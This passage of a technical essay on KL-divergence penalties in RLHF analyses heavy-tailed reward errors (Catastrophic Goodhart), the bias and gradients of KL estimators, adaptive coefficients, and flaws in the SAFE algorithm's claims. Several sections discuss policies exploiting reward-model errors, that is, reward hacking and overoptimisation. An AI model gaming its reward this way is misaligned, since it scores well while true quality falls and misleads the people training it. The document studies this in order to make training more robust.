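Updating the reference periodically gave higher accuracy than leaving it fixed. For the Qwen3 model, updating it at every step produced fast early gains but then instability, so the final recipe froze it after 180 steps. The anchors add about 25% to the compute needed to generate responses.

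This remedy requires a way to identify correct responses. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent would be reference responses that the reward model scores highly, but some of those scores could be mistaken. The experiments also cannot show whether anchors would help a critic, because DAPO has no critic.

### When the reward has a heavy tail

The KL penalty can also fail if reward errors are occasionally enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality of a response and $X$ is the reward model's error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $t$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $t$.

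They prove that if the reference policy's rewards have a heavy tail, some policies reach any average reward one chooses while their KL from the reference is as close to zero as one likes. The construction takes all responses with a reward above $t$ and raises their total probability to about $1/t$. They contribute at least 1 to the average reward, since each is worth more than $t$. Whether this is cheap depends on how rare such responses were before. The table compares a heavy tail, $t^{-3}$, with an exponential one:

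| Threshold $t$ | New probability of exceeding it | KL with tail $t^{-3}$ | KL with tail $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.000027 | 1.00 |

When the reward is heavy-tailed, the policy can achieve the same gain in reward with less and less KL divergence by relying on rarer responses with more extreme rewards. If true quality is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference cannot be much better than it, so nearly all of the gain comes from error in the reward. No positive $\beta$ prevents this, because the KL penalty on such a policy approaches zero.

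The theorem shows that these policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. A policy can also earn more reward by moving far from the reference, which Kwa and colleagues expect to be the more likely result of an ordinary KL penalty.

If $V$ and $X$ both have light tails, by contrast, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without bound as $\beta$ approaches zero, provided that $V$ and $X$ are independent and quality has no upper limit. Under these assumptions a weaker penalty is better, because a high score is always some evidence of high quality.

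Independence between the reward model's errors and true quality is essential, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that it holds in practice. Suppose the errors average zero but are large for mediocre responses and absent for excellent ones. The very highest scores then go mostly to mediocre responses whose errors happen to be large and positive. This kind of dependence could explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, even if their reward models had no heavy tail.

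To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which has a light tail. Scores for random tokens looked normal for the smaller model and were ambiguous for the larger one. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, and its KL would have been 13.35 because the Llama model was so unlikely to write that sequence.

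The catastrophic case is therefore more of a risk with future rewards than with these two models. Clipping the reward to a fixed range rules it out, and a reward of 0 or 1 is already bounded. But clipping doesn't help with the moderate errors in the odds table, where a difference of 0.1 is enough.

### The entropy bonus inside the penalty

A defence of the penalty starts from an identity:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi)+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)].$$

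Subtracting $\beta$ times the KL thus adds an entropy bonus with coefficient $\beta$ and a reward for text that is likely under the reference. In the ten-answer example this second term is constant, so the penalty acts only as an entropy bonus. Entropy falls from 2.30 to 0.01, a drop equal to the reverse KL of 2.29.

When the reference is uneven, the second term can outweigh the bonus. Suppose the reference gives two responses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Narrowing the policy to 0.99 and 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.07 nats, while broadening it to 0.5 each gives 0.51 nats. The penalty is therefore much larger for a large rise in entropy than for a further fall.

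*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity to derive the optimal policy and notes that, for any positive $\beta$, this policy gives nonzero probability to every response that has nonzero probability under the reference policy. It concludes that a policy trained this way cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution.

The optimum does have full support, but this provides little practical protection. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimum can reduce a response's probability by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference, which is about 500 million at $\beta=0.05$ and $10^{43}$ at 0.01. A policy with odds of 22,000 to 1 between the two responses has full support, but it would write the less likely one about once in 22,000 samples for that prompt. Full support also doesn't require the penalty, because a softmax with finite logits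 never assigns zero probability.

The KL penalty often works well enough. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs with a learned reward, it kept training stable where a separate entropy bonus did not. A larger $\beta$ also keeps the odds moderate, but it reduces the gain in reward.

### Errors in the critic

Everything so far assumes that the policy can find the optimum of its objective. In PPO, whether it can depends on the critic, but the KL penalty depends only on the probabilities of the policy and the reference. If two runs had the same policy and reference, the penalty would be the same even if one critic were accurate and the other overestimated value by 0.3 at certain points.

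Suppose $\lambda=0$ and the critic persistently overrates the state after one token by 0.1. The policy then updates as if that token added an extra 0.1 to the reward. By the odds formula, the KL penalty offsets this error only once the token's odds relative to its alternatives are $e^{0.1/\beta}$ times those under the reference policy. That factor is 7.4 at $\beta=0.05$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.01$. Further training may correct the critic well before then.

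The critic predicts the reward minus the KL penalty, so its predictions can also end up too high when the penalty grows. If the KL from the reference grows from 0 to 20 nats at $\beta=0.05$, the correct prediction at the start of a response falls by one point relative to the reward model's score, and a critic that lagged behind would overestimate the return by up to one point.

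## How the KL penalty is estimated and applied in practice

Implementations estimate the KL penalty from the responses the policy has just generated. Computing it exactly would require the probability of every possible response, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than $10^{900}$ responses of 200 tokens. Some common estimates apply a different penalty from the intended one, and one applies no penalty on average.

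### Three estimators

Schulman (2020) compared the usual estimators in a blog post, *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a token sampled from the policy, let $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be its probabilities under the policy and the reference. Then

$$k_1=\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}},\qquad k_2=\tfrac12\Big(\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big)^2,\qquad k_3=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}-1-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}.$$

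| π | π_ref | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

$k_1$ is the log ratio used in PPO's usual per-token penalty. A single sample of it can be negative, but the true KL cannot, because the policy samples tokens with positive log ratios more often than the reference would. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8 under the policy and 0.4 and 0.6 under the reference, $k_1$ is −0.69 for the first token and 0.29 for the second, and its average under the policy is 0.09. $k_3$ has the same average but is never negative, while $k_2$ averages 0.08.

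Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation of a single-sample $k_1$ estimate was 20 times the true KL, compared with 1.4 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At that noise level, an average of 100 samples of $k_1$ would be negative about 31% of the time, but an average of 10,000 almost never would. When the true KL was 0.5, the three estimators were about equally noisy, and $k_2$ was 25% too high on average.

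$k_3$ has low noise only when the two policies are close. If the policy has cut a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and then samples that token, $k_1$ is −6.2 but $k_3$ is 493.

A less noisy alternative is to sample only the preceding text and calculate the KL between the two models' next-token distributions exactly, by summing over the vocabulary. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator that does this. The sum at each position is never negative, but it requires both models' full output distributions, which take much more memory than the probabilities of the sampled tokens.

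### Estimating the gradient

An estimator can have the right average and still produce the wrong gradient. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, start from the fact that changing the policy's weights changes the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)].$$

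The gradient of the expected KL estimate has two terms. The first is the change in the estimate for a given response, and the second is the effect of the policy generating that response more or less often. If the estimator is in the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first term, because it treats the sampled text as fixed. The policy gradient produces only the second term if the estimator is in the reward.

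For $k_1$, the reference does not depend on the weights, so $\nabla k_1=\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. On fresh samples, its average is

$$\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=\nabla 1=0.$$

Adding $k_1$ to the loss therefore adds noise but does not, on average, pull the policy towards the reference, whatever the value of $\beta$. If $k_1$ is in the reward instead, it gives the complete gradient of the reverse KL, because the term this leaves out is zero.

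When $k_3$ is used in the loss, its average gradient is that of the forward KL (which Tang and Munos call the reverse KL). This gradient comes entirely from the added term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi-1$, whose average value is zero. Multiplying that term by any constant $c$ leaves the KL estimate unbiased but makes the penalty $c$ times as strong. Differentiating $k_2$ gives $k_1\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, so $k_2$ has the correct average gradient when used in the loss, even though its value is biased.

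In the two-token example, these are the average gradients with respect to the logit of the token that the policy gives 0.2 and the reference 0.4:

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | −0.157 |
| k1 | Loss | 0 |
| k2 | Loss | −0.157 |
| k3 | Loss | −0.200 |
| k3 | Reward | +0.043 |

Training moves against the gradient of the penalty, so a negative gradient raises the token's probability towards its reference probability of 0.4. With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty instead pushes the token further below its reference probability. This happens because $k_3$ is 0.31 for a token at half its reference probability and only 0.19 for one at twice that probability, so the policy can lower its average penalty by producing the underused token even less often. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.4 and the reference gives it 0.2, the $k_3$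 penalty pushes in the right direction, but at only 15% of the correct strength.

Even a correct gradient for each token's KL omits part of the gradient of the whole response's KL. For example, if the policy and the reference give an opening word the same probability, but the policy departs from the reference by 5 nats in the text that follows, a loss on each token's own KL does not discourage that opening. The complete gradient multiplies $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ by the sum of $k_1$ from position $t$ to the end of the response.

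When PPO adds the $k_1$ KL estimate to the reward as a penalty and $\lambda=1$, each token's return includes all later KL penalties. At lower values of $\lambda$, distant penalties affect the advantage mainly through the critic's predictions, so critic errors can distort the KL penalty as well as the reward.

### When the wrong gradient matters

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. With $\beta$ at 0.001, using $k_3$ in the loss gave about the same reward at a given KL as using the correct gradient. They suggest this is because the policy stayed close enough to the reference for the forward and reverse KL to be nearly equal. With $k_1$ in the loss, the policy reached the same reward only at a higher KL, for every $\beta$ they tested.

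The results differed when the policy started far from the reference model. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL alone. With $k_3$ in the loss, the KL hardly fell, but with the correct gradient for each token it fell steadily. Including each token's effect on later tokens in the gradient made the KL fall faster.

Tang and Munos identify these errors in two widely used open-source projects, TRL and Open Instruct, and in the published pseudocode for GRPO, which puts $k_3$ in the loss.

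In GRPO, the forward KL rises steeply when the policy drops responses that the reference would give, but the penalty can act on a neglected token only when the policy samples it. If a token has probability 0.5 under the reference and 0.0001 under the policy, nearly all of the average correction comes from the one sample in 10,000 where it appears, so a typical batch would contain no correction and a rare batch would contain an enormous one. The penalty also compares the policy with the reference only after text that the current policy wrote, so it doesn't measure how they differ after an opening the policy no longer uses.

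### A comparison of estimators

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with $\beta$ between 0.05 and 1. They used RLOO, which has no critic, and a verifiable reward.

| Estimator and placement | Training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
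| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every coefficient tested except 0.1. The Qwen model was unstable at 1, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it was stable at 0.1. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the penalty's noise, since the penalty has no effect on average.

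They attribute the collapse that occurs when $k_3$ is in the reward to high bias and noise. The penalty on a single token can also be far larger than the reward for a correct answer, which is 1. At $\beta=0.05$, the token whose probability fell from 0.5 to 0.001 would incur a penalty of about 25 when the policy sampled it.

The stability of $k_3$ in the loss is less surprising, because it still pulls the policy towards the reference, though by a different measure. But $k_1$ in the reward gave better results. At $\beta=0.05$, the Qwen model's scores were higher by a relative 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. Llama's were higher by 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences.

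Shah and colleagues also added each estimator to both the reward and the loss, which restores the complete gradient. In the two-token example, the reward and loss figures for $k_3$ add up to −0.157, the same as for $k_1$ in the reward. In a test at $\beta=0.1$, all three correct configurations outperformed $k_3$ in the loss, so the gradient error is a likelier cause of the difference than the placement.

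Two penalties with the same $\beta$ can restrain the policy by different amounts. Performance in these experiments improved as $\beta$ fell, and in a separate test on predicting the behaviour of code, training without any penalty worked best. The correct gradient may therefore have helped partly by restraining the policy less. Comparing the methods at equal KL, as Tang and Munos did, would help to separate this effect from the benefit of using the correct gradient.

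In the Qwen checkpoints that Shah and colleagues examined, policies trained with $k_1$ in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, had lower entropy and higher forward KL than those trained with $k_3$ in the loss. The $k_1$ policies were thus narrower, and they also scored higher. Shah and colleagues do not claim that either measurement explains the difference in scores.

### Asynchronous training

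Large training runs often generate text asynchronously, so the policy that generates a response may be several updates older than the policy being trained on it. In that case, none of the four configurations gives the correct gradient for the whole response. Shah and colleagues tested them on Countdown, a number puzzle, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with $\beta$ at 0.005 and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20. Training was unstable with no penalty, with $k_1$ in the loss, or with $k_3$ in the reward. Putting $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss stabilised it.

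The same pattern appeared with Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics at an asynchrony level of 10, and $k_1$ in the reward again scored higher than $k_3$ in the loss. So even a small, biased penalty can help when the training data is out of date, although using no penalty may be best without asynchrony.

### Evidence from PPO with a reward model

An earlier experiment used the full RLHF setup, with a critic and a learned reward. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with $\beta$ at 0.02. They put each penalty in the reward and updated only about 0.2% of the model's parameters, using a method called LoRA. Language models then compared the responses with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003:

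| Penalty in the reward | Win rate after 100 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| k1 | 46.7 |
| k1, with negative values set to 0 | 47.5 |
| k2 | 47.1 |
| k3 | 49.0 |
| None | 48.2 |

Sun and colleagues report no collapse with $k_3$. When they measured the true KL over the whole vocabulary, it grew more slowly with $k_1$ and $k_2$ than with $k_3$ or no penalty. This is expected from the gradient formula. With $k_3$ in the reward, the average gradient is the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL. The two nearly cancel when the policy is close to the reference, so the penalty was probably too weak to help or harm training much.

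The difference from Shah and colleagues' results could come from the smaller coefficient or from LoRA, which leaves most of the weights unchanged. Sun and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the test with full training.

Setting negative values of $k_1$ to zero biases both the estimate and the gradient. In the two-token example, it raises the average estimate from 0.09 to 0.23. Because the neglected token no longer receives a bonus, the penalty's push to raise that token's probability also falls to less than a third of its correct strength.

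### Clipping the log ratio

Another common way to reduce noise is to clip the log ratio of a whole response, $\ell=\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, to a range from $-\tau$ to $\tau$. Tang and colleagues, whose bound on reward model error uses the coverage coefficient, prove that this changes the objective by at most

$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\max(|\ell(y)|-\tau,\,0)\big],$$

averaged over prompts. More samples do not reduce this error. Suppose half of the responses have a log ratio of 4 and the other half 30. Clipping at 10 lowers the average from 17 to 7, so at $\beta=0.05$ the penalty falls from 0.85 to 0.35. It also removes the incentive to stop drifting, because a response with a log ratio of 30 costs no more than one with 10.

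Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances this error against sampling noise. For an evaluation with 10,000 prompts, one response each and 95% confidence, their rule would clip about 6% of the responses. With 64 prompts, the batch size Ivison and colleagues used, it would clip 74%. The rule minimises a worst-case bound on the error in measuring the objective from a sample. It was not designed to control drift during training, and clipping three quarters of the penalties would probably control drift poorly.

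### Choosing and adapting the coefficient

Developers have mostly chosen $\beta$ by trial and error. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, human ratings were highest when $\beta$ was about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 for most runs and describes its choice as ad hoc, aimed at a KL range the team considered reasonable. Such values carry over to another project only if its reward has a similar scale.

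Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore set a target KL, $K^*$, and adjusted $\beta$ during training. If $K_t$ is the estimated KL at update $t$, its relative error is $K_t/K^*-1$. They limited this error to between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives $e_t$, and then changed the coefficient in proportion:

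$$\beta_{t+1}=(1+0.1\,e_t)\,\beta_t.$$

With a target of 8 nats, the rule works like this:

| Estimated KL | Relative error | Error after clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | +0.50 | +0.20 | +2% |
| 8.4 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.5% |
| 6 | −0.25 | −0.20 | −2% |
| −1 | −1.125 | −0.20 | −2% |

$\beta$ changes by at most 2% per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates. The rule weakens the penalty equally for all KL estimates below 6.4, including negative ones.

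That is harmless if the estimate is negative by chance, which in a large batch happens only when the true KL is close to zero. A negative estimate that persists in large batches has to have another cause, and often the samples do not come from the distribution that the code is scoring. If an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote the text, the average of $k_1$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\|\pi_\theta),$$

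which is negative whenever the older policy is closer to the reference than to the current policy. The current policy may by then have moved a long way. After 100 such estimates in a row, $\beta$ would be at 13% of its original value, and restoring it would take about another 100 updates at the maximum rate.

Using $k_3$ would hide this problem without solving it. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ stays non-negative on tokens from another source but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. A safer controller would leave $\beta$ unchanged when the estimate is clearly negative, until someone has checked the sampling settings and the age of the text.

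### What a changing coefficient does to the critic

Ziegler and colleagues do not discuss how their rule affects the critic, but because the reward includes the penalty, the critic's target changes with $\beta$ even if the policy stays the same. If 20 nats of KL are still to come and $\beta$ rises from 0.05 to 0.06, the correct prediction immediately falls by 0.2, and the critic overestimates by that amount until it adapts. When $\beta$ falls, the critic underestimates.

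The controller limits each change in the KL coefficient to 2%, so an increase from around 0.05 lowers the correct value prediction by only about 0.02. If the critic lags behind, a long series of these increases can still leave it overestimating value by about as much as one large increase would.

When the KL coefficient is raised, the critic still predicts returns under the old, weaker penalty, so it overestimates value most where the rest of the response will add the most KL. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantages depend partly on these estimates and temporarily favour tokens that lead to text far from the reference. The stronger penalty therefore takes full effect only after the critic has adjusted to it.

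If the KL penalty is in the loss instead of the reward, the critic predicts only the score, so changing $\beta$ does not change its target. With the $k_2$ estimator, the loss gives the correct gradient of the KL at each token on samples from the current policy, but it ignores how each token affects the KL at later tokens.

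## Controlling value, drift and entropy together: the SAFE algorithm

SAFE tries to control all three failures through a single loss. It keeps PPO's clipped objective and adds a second critic, a KL penalty that applies only above a moving threshold, and a factor that strengthens the penalty as entropy falls. Maity writes the total loss as

$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+0.5\,L_{\text{value}}+L_{\text{KL}}-c\,H(\pi_\theta),$$

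where $c$ is the coefficient of an ordinary entropy bonus. His own formulas contradict parts of his explanation, and his experiment cannot show which component helped.

### Two critics and a soft minimum

SAFE's critic is a shared network with two output layers, which give two predictions, $V_1$ and $V_2$. It combines them as

$$V_{\text{soft}}=-\alpha\log\Big(\tfrac12\big[e^{-V_1/\alpha}+e^{-V_2/\alpha}\big]\Big).$$

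The result always lies between the lower prediction and the average. For predictions of 0.6 and 0.8, it is 0.607 at $\alpha=0.01$, 0.657 at $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.695 at $\alpha=1$.

SAFE subtracts $V_{\text{soft}}$ from the normalised reward, so a more pessimistic value estimate raises the advantage. Suppose a response earns a normalised reward of 2 and the critics predict 0.5 and 1.5. Subtracting their average gives an advantage of 1.0, but subtracting the soft minimum at $\alpha=0.1$ gives 1.43. In an appendix, Maity argues that pessimism makes unusually high-scoring responses less attractive, but his formula does the opposite. His description fits the method by Fujimoto and colleagues, which uses the smaller prediction in the target for the preceding action.

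SAFE then standardises the advantages within each batch, which removes any pessimism that applies equally to every response. The remaining pessimism raises the advantage of responses on which the critics disagree most.

The critic's loss also works against pessimism. Fujimoto and colleagues trained each critic separately, but SAFE fits the soft minimum, $V_{\text{soft}}$, directly to the reward. If the average reward is 0.7, training pushes $V_{\text{soft}}$ towards 0.7. At $\alpha=0.1$, the two predictions could then be 0.65 and 0.80, and the combined estimate would no longer be pessimistic.

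SAFE's critic can overestimate the average reward because it uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of extreme rewards by growing linearly instead of quadratically for large errors. Suppose nine responses earn 0 and one earns −10. The average is −1, but if the loss becomes linear at an error of 1, the best prediction is about −0.11. A few very bad responses, which are likely when a policy starts to degenerate, would therefore make the critic's estimate too high.

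Maity also keeps slowly updated copies of the critics to stabilise bootstrapping, which he treats as a source of overestimation. But SAFE's critic trains directly on the final reward, without bootstrapping. The printed algorithm updates the copies and never uses them for anything else.

### When the KL penalty applies

For the penalty, SAFE averages the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the tokens in a batch and smooths the result:

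$$\bar D_t=0.9\,\bar D_{t-1}+0.1\,\hat D_t.$$

The penalty is zero while $\bar D_t$ is at or below the threshold $\tau_t$. Above it,

$$L_{\text{KL}}=\lambda_{\text{KL}}(\bar D_t-\tau_t)^2\,\max\!\left(0.5,\ \frac{2.0}{H(\pi_\theta)+0.1}\right),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor is the entropy gate, and the 2.0 in it is an entropy floor that Maity chose.

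| Entropy | Entropy gate |
|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 0.65 |
| 2.0 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 1.82 |
| 0.5 | 3.33 |

The gate strengthens the penalty only when entropy is below 1.9. In the experiment, entropy reportedly stayed above 2.0, so the gate only weakened the penalty. An entropy of 2.0 is equivalent to an even choice among about seven tokens, which is far from collapse. The experiment therefore did not test how the gate works when entropy is low.

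The gate also cannot prevent narrowing that keeps the KL below the threshold, because it multiplies the KL penalty, which is zero there. If the probabilities of two tokens shift from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.99 and 0.01, entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.06 nats, but the KL rises by only 0.07 nats. SAFE's threshold is never below 0.1, so if most positions changed this way, only the entropy bonus would counteract the narrowing. With a broader reference policy, the penalty would start at an earlier stage of narrowing.

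Even above the threshold, the penalty as written may do little to bring the policy back towards the reference. It places the $k_1$ estimator in the loss, where its average gradient is zero on fresh samples. Squaring the estimate produces a small average gradient towards the reference, but its size is inversely proportional to the number of tokens in the batch, about 2,000 here. On later passes over the same batch, lowering the average log ratio makes the sampled text less likely, whether or not this moves the policy towards the reference. If the code instead treats the estimate as a fixed number, the penalty has no gradient through the KL.

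Maity describes the KL estimate as a control signal and not a strict measure of divergence, but his formula uses it as the KL penalty itself. His description would be reasonable if the estimate instead set the strength of a separate, correct KL penalty.

### A threshold that follows reward growth

SAFE raises the threshold when the reward is growing quickly and lowers it when growth is slow. It smooths the reward with a decay factor of 0.95, takes the change since the previous step and subtracts a target of 0.001:

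$$e_t=\Delta\mathrm{EMA}(r_t)-0.001.$$

The threshold is then

$$\tau_t=\Big(\tau_{\text{base}}+K_p e_t+K_i\sum_{k=0}^{t}e_k+K_d(e_t-e_{t-1})\Big)\phi_t,$$

limited to the range from 0.1 to 0.6. This is a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, whose three terms respond to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in error. SAFE limits the sum to between −1 and 1.

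The multiplier $\phi_t$ depends on the stage of training. It is 1.5 for roughly the first 50 steps, and 1.2 while the average reward over the last 50 steps is more than 0.01 above the average of the 50 before. It is 0.8 on a plateau, but 1.0 once rewards are steady and above 0.7. The 0.7 threshold depends on the scale of the reward model, so it would need changing for a different reward model.

Control of the KL penalty predates SAFE. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that an early version of PPO doubled or halved the coefficient to keep the KL near a target. In 2020, Stooke and colleagues used PID control for penalties in constrained reinforcement learning. Both methods adjust a penalty to correct an error, as does the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used.

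SAFE's controller may instead reinforce the trend it measures. If the reward grows slowly, the threshold falls, which gives the policy less room to improve and may slow growth further. Maity presents adjusting the threshold this way as a means of allowing more drift while drift is productive. But Gao and colleagues found that a learned reward can keep growing while true quality falls, and SAFE would then tend to relax the threshold when it should tighten it.

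The growth target is also unrealistic. A rise of 0.001 per step would add 2.0 to the reward over 2,000 steps, but the highest reward in any of the runs was 0.748. The error is therefore usually negative. If the smoothed reward rises by 0.1, the sum of errors reaches its limit of −1 after about 1,100 steps, so this term mostly lowers the threshold over time. A sudden failure has only a modest effect by comparison. If the reward falls by 0.30 over 150 steps, the average error is −0.003, compared with −0.001 when the reward is flat.

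### The reported collapse

To motivate SAFE, Maity describes a late collapse in one run. Between steps 1,400 and 1,550, the KL estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 and the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. The table's caption is garbled, but it names the double soft critic with a standard KL penalty, so this was not a failure of ordinary PPO. The soft minimum was already in use and did not prevent the collapse. The main comparison has no results for this configuration.

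A working penalty with SAFE's threshold would have had time to respond. If the KL rose steadily, the smoothed estimate would have crossed a threshold of 0.1 after about 17 steps and one of 0.6 after about 44. The collapse therefore supports using a penalty that responds to rising KL, but it doesn't support using the pessimistic critic.

### Results of the experiment

Maity trained Qwen2.5-3B using LoRA with a rank of 128 on 5,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about conversations with an assistant. ArmoRM, an 8-billion-parameter model, provided the reward. Each run had 2,000 steps with a batch size of 16, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for both the policy and the critic, and a clipping range of 20%.

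SAFE was compared with PPO and with an earlier variant that used an asymmetric KL penalty. This variant penalises positive KL estimates above a threshold, ignores negative ones and reacts to how fast the estimate is rising.

| | PPO | Asymmetric KL | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.689 | 0.672 | 0.725 |
| Reward over the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.729 |
| Highest reward | 0.748 | 0.747 | 0.748 |
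| Reward drops of more than 20% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Value-loss spikes above 0.1 | 28 | 1,256 | 435 |

SAFE's mean reward was 0.036 higher than PPO's, but the gap was only 0.003 by the end of training. The difference in the means therefore comes from PPO's lower and more variable rewards earlier, including its two crashes. The runs provide little evidence that SAFE ends with a better policy.

The asymmetric variant had a lower mean and final reward than PPO and just as many crashes, so an asymmetric penalty was evidently not enough. SAFE's better result could come from the entropy gate, the moving threshold, some other change or chance. Maity acknowledges that he did not isolate the effects of the components or systematically test the eight or more settings that SAFE requires.

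With only one run of each method, two crashes against none is weak evidence that the methods differ. If crashes happened independently at an average rate of two per run, about 14% of runs would have none.

The reported statistical tests make the evidence look much stronger than it is. Welch's t-test on the rewards gives $t=18.9$, with a p-value below $10^{-75}$. The published means and standard deviations reproduce this figure if each method has 2,000 independent observations. But the policy barely changes between consecutive steps, so their rewards are correlated. If 100 steps carried only as much information as one independent observation, $t$ would be 1.9. Even a test that accounted for this correlation would compare only two particular runs, so it could not show whether the difference would recur with new random seeds.

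Maity's preprint gives two values for SAFE's mean KL, 0.173 in one table and −0.053 in another, while PPO's is 0.131 in both. The reported p-value of 0.10 for the difference in KL matches 0.173. With −0.053, the same calculation gives $t\approx7$, so the difference would be significant, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

### Other gaps in the evidence

The comparison with PPO is hard to judge because Maity does not give the baseline's KL coefficient. PPO's final KL estimate was 0.69. If this is a per-token average, as his formula indicates, a typical 124-token response had diverged from the reference by about 86 nats. At $\beta=0.05$ the penalty would be 4.3, almost six times the highest reward in the run. Either the coefficient was much smaller or the logged figure measures something else. With a stronger penalty, PPO might not have crashed.

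SAFE's value loss is also surprisingly low. If the rewards were normalised to a standard deviation of 1, a critic that always predicted the average would have a loss of about 0.4 to 0.5. SAFE's final loss was 0.0075, which implies a typical error of about 0.12 standard deviations. A critic could hardly predict a response's score that well before seeing most of the response. SAFE's critic may have evaluated completed responses. In that case, subtracting its prediction would remove much of the reward signal the policy needs and also bias the policy gradient.

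Maity takes SAFE's consistent response lengths as a sign of controlled training. SAFE's responses averaged 127.3 tokens with a standard deviation of 3.1, compared with a standard deviation of 12.6 for PPO. A generation limit of 128 tokens would produce a similar pattern by cutting off nearly every response, although Maity does not list one in the experimental setup.

The preprint contains two other inconsistencies about what was run. The setup lists a safety check that scales down updates with a high predicted KL, but according to the method section, this check was not active during training. The timing results imply about 500 steps rather than 2,000, based on a total of 1,952 seconds at 3.9 seconds per step.

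Maity also doesn't measure quality separately from the training reward. He set aside 500 prompts for evaluation but reports no scores on them. He says that SAFE's resistance to reward hacking, meaning exploitation of reward model errors, is a hypothesis. In support, he argues that SAFE keeps the policy closer to the reference than PPO does, but SAFE has the higher mean KL in the table he cites. He also argues that exploitation tends to have low entropy, which would strengthen the penalty. However, in Çağatan and Akgün's runs, the smallest model's entropy bonus grew during overoptimisation, and rising entropy would weaken SAFE's penalty.

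Maity posted the preprint on 4 February 2026 and a second version five days later. No one appears to have independently replicated the results. Maity calls SAFE suitable for production in the abstract, but acknowledges in the conclusion that this would need tests with other models, other tasks and longer runs.

### Why the KL estimates are negative

The asymmetric variant's KL estimate averaged −0.241 over its whole run (the minus sign is missing in one passage), with a standard deviation of 0.661. This average is hard to attribute to chance, because it would be 2.3 standard errors below zero even if only one step in 50 counted as independent.

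SAFE's estimates must also have been negative for a substantial part of training. Maity reports that they fell by 1.30 between the first and last thirds of the run. If every third had averaged zero or more, the overall mean would have been at least 0.43, well above either published figure.

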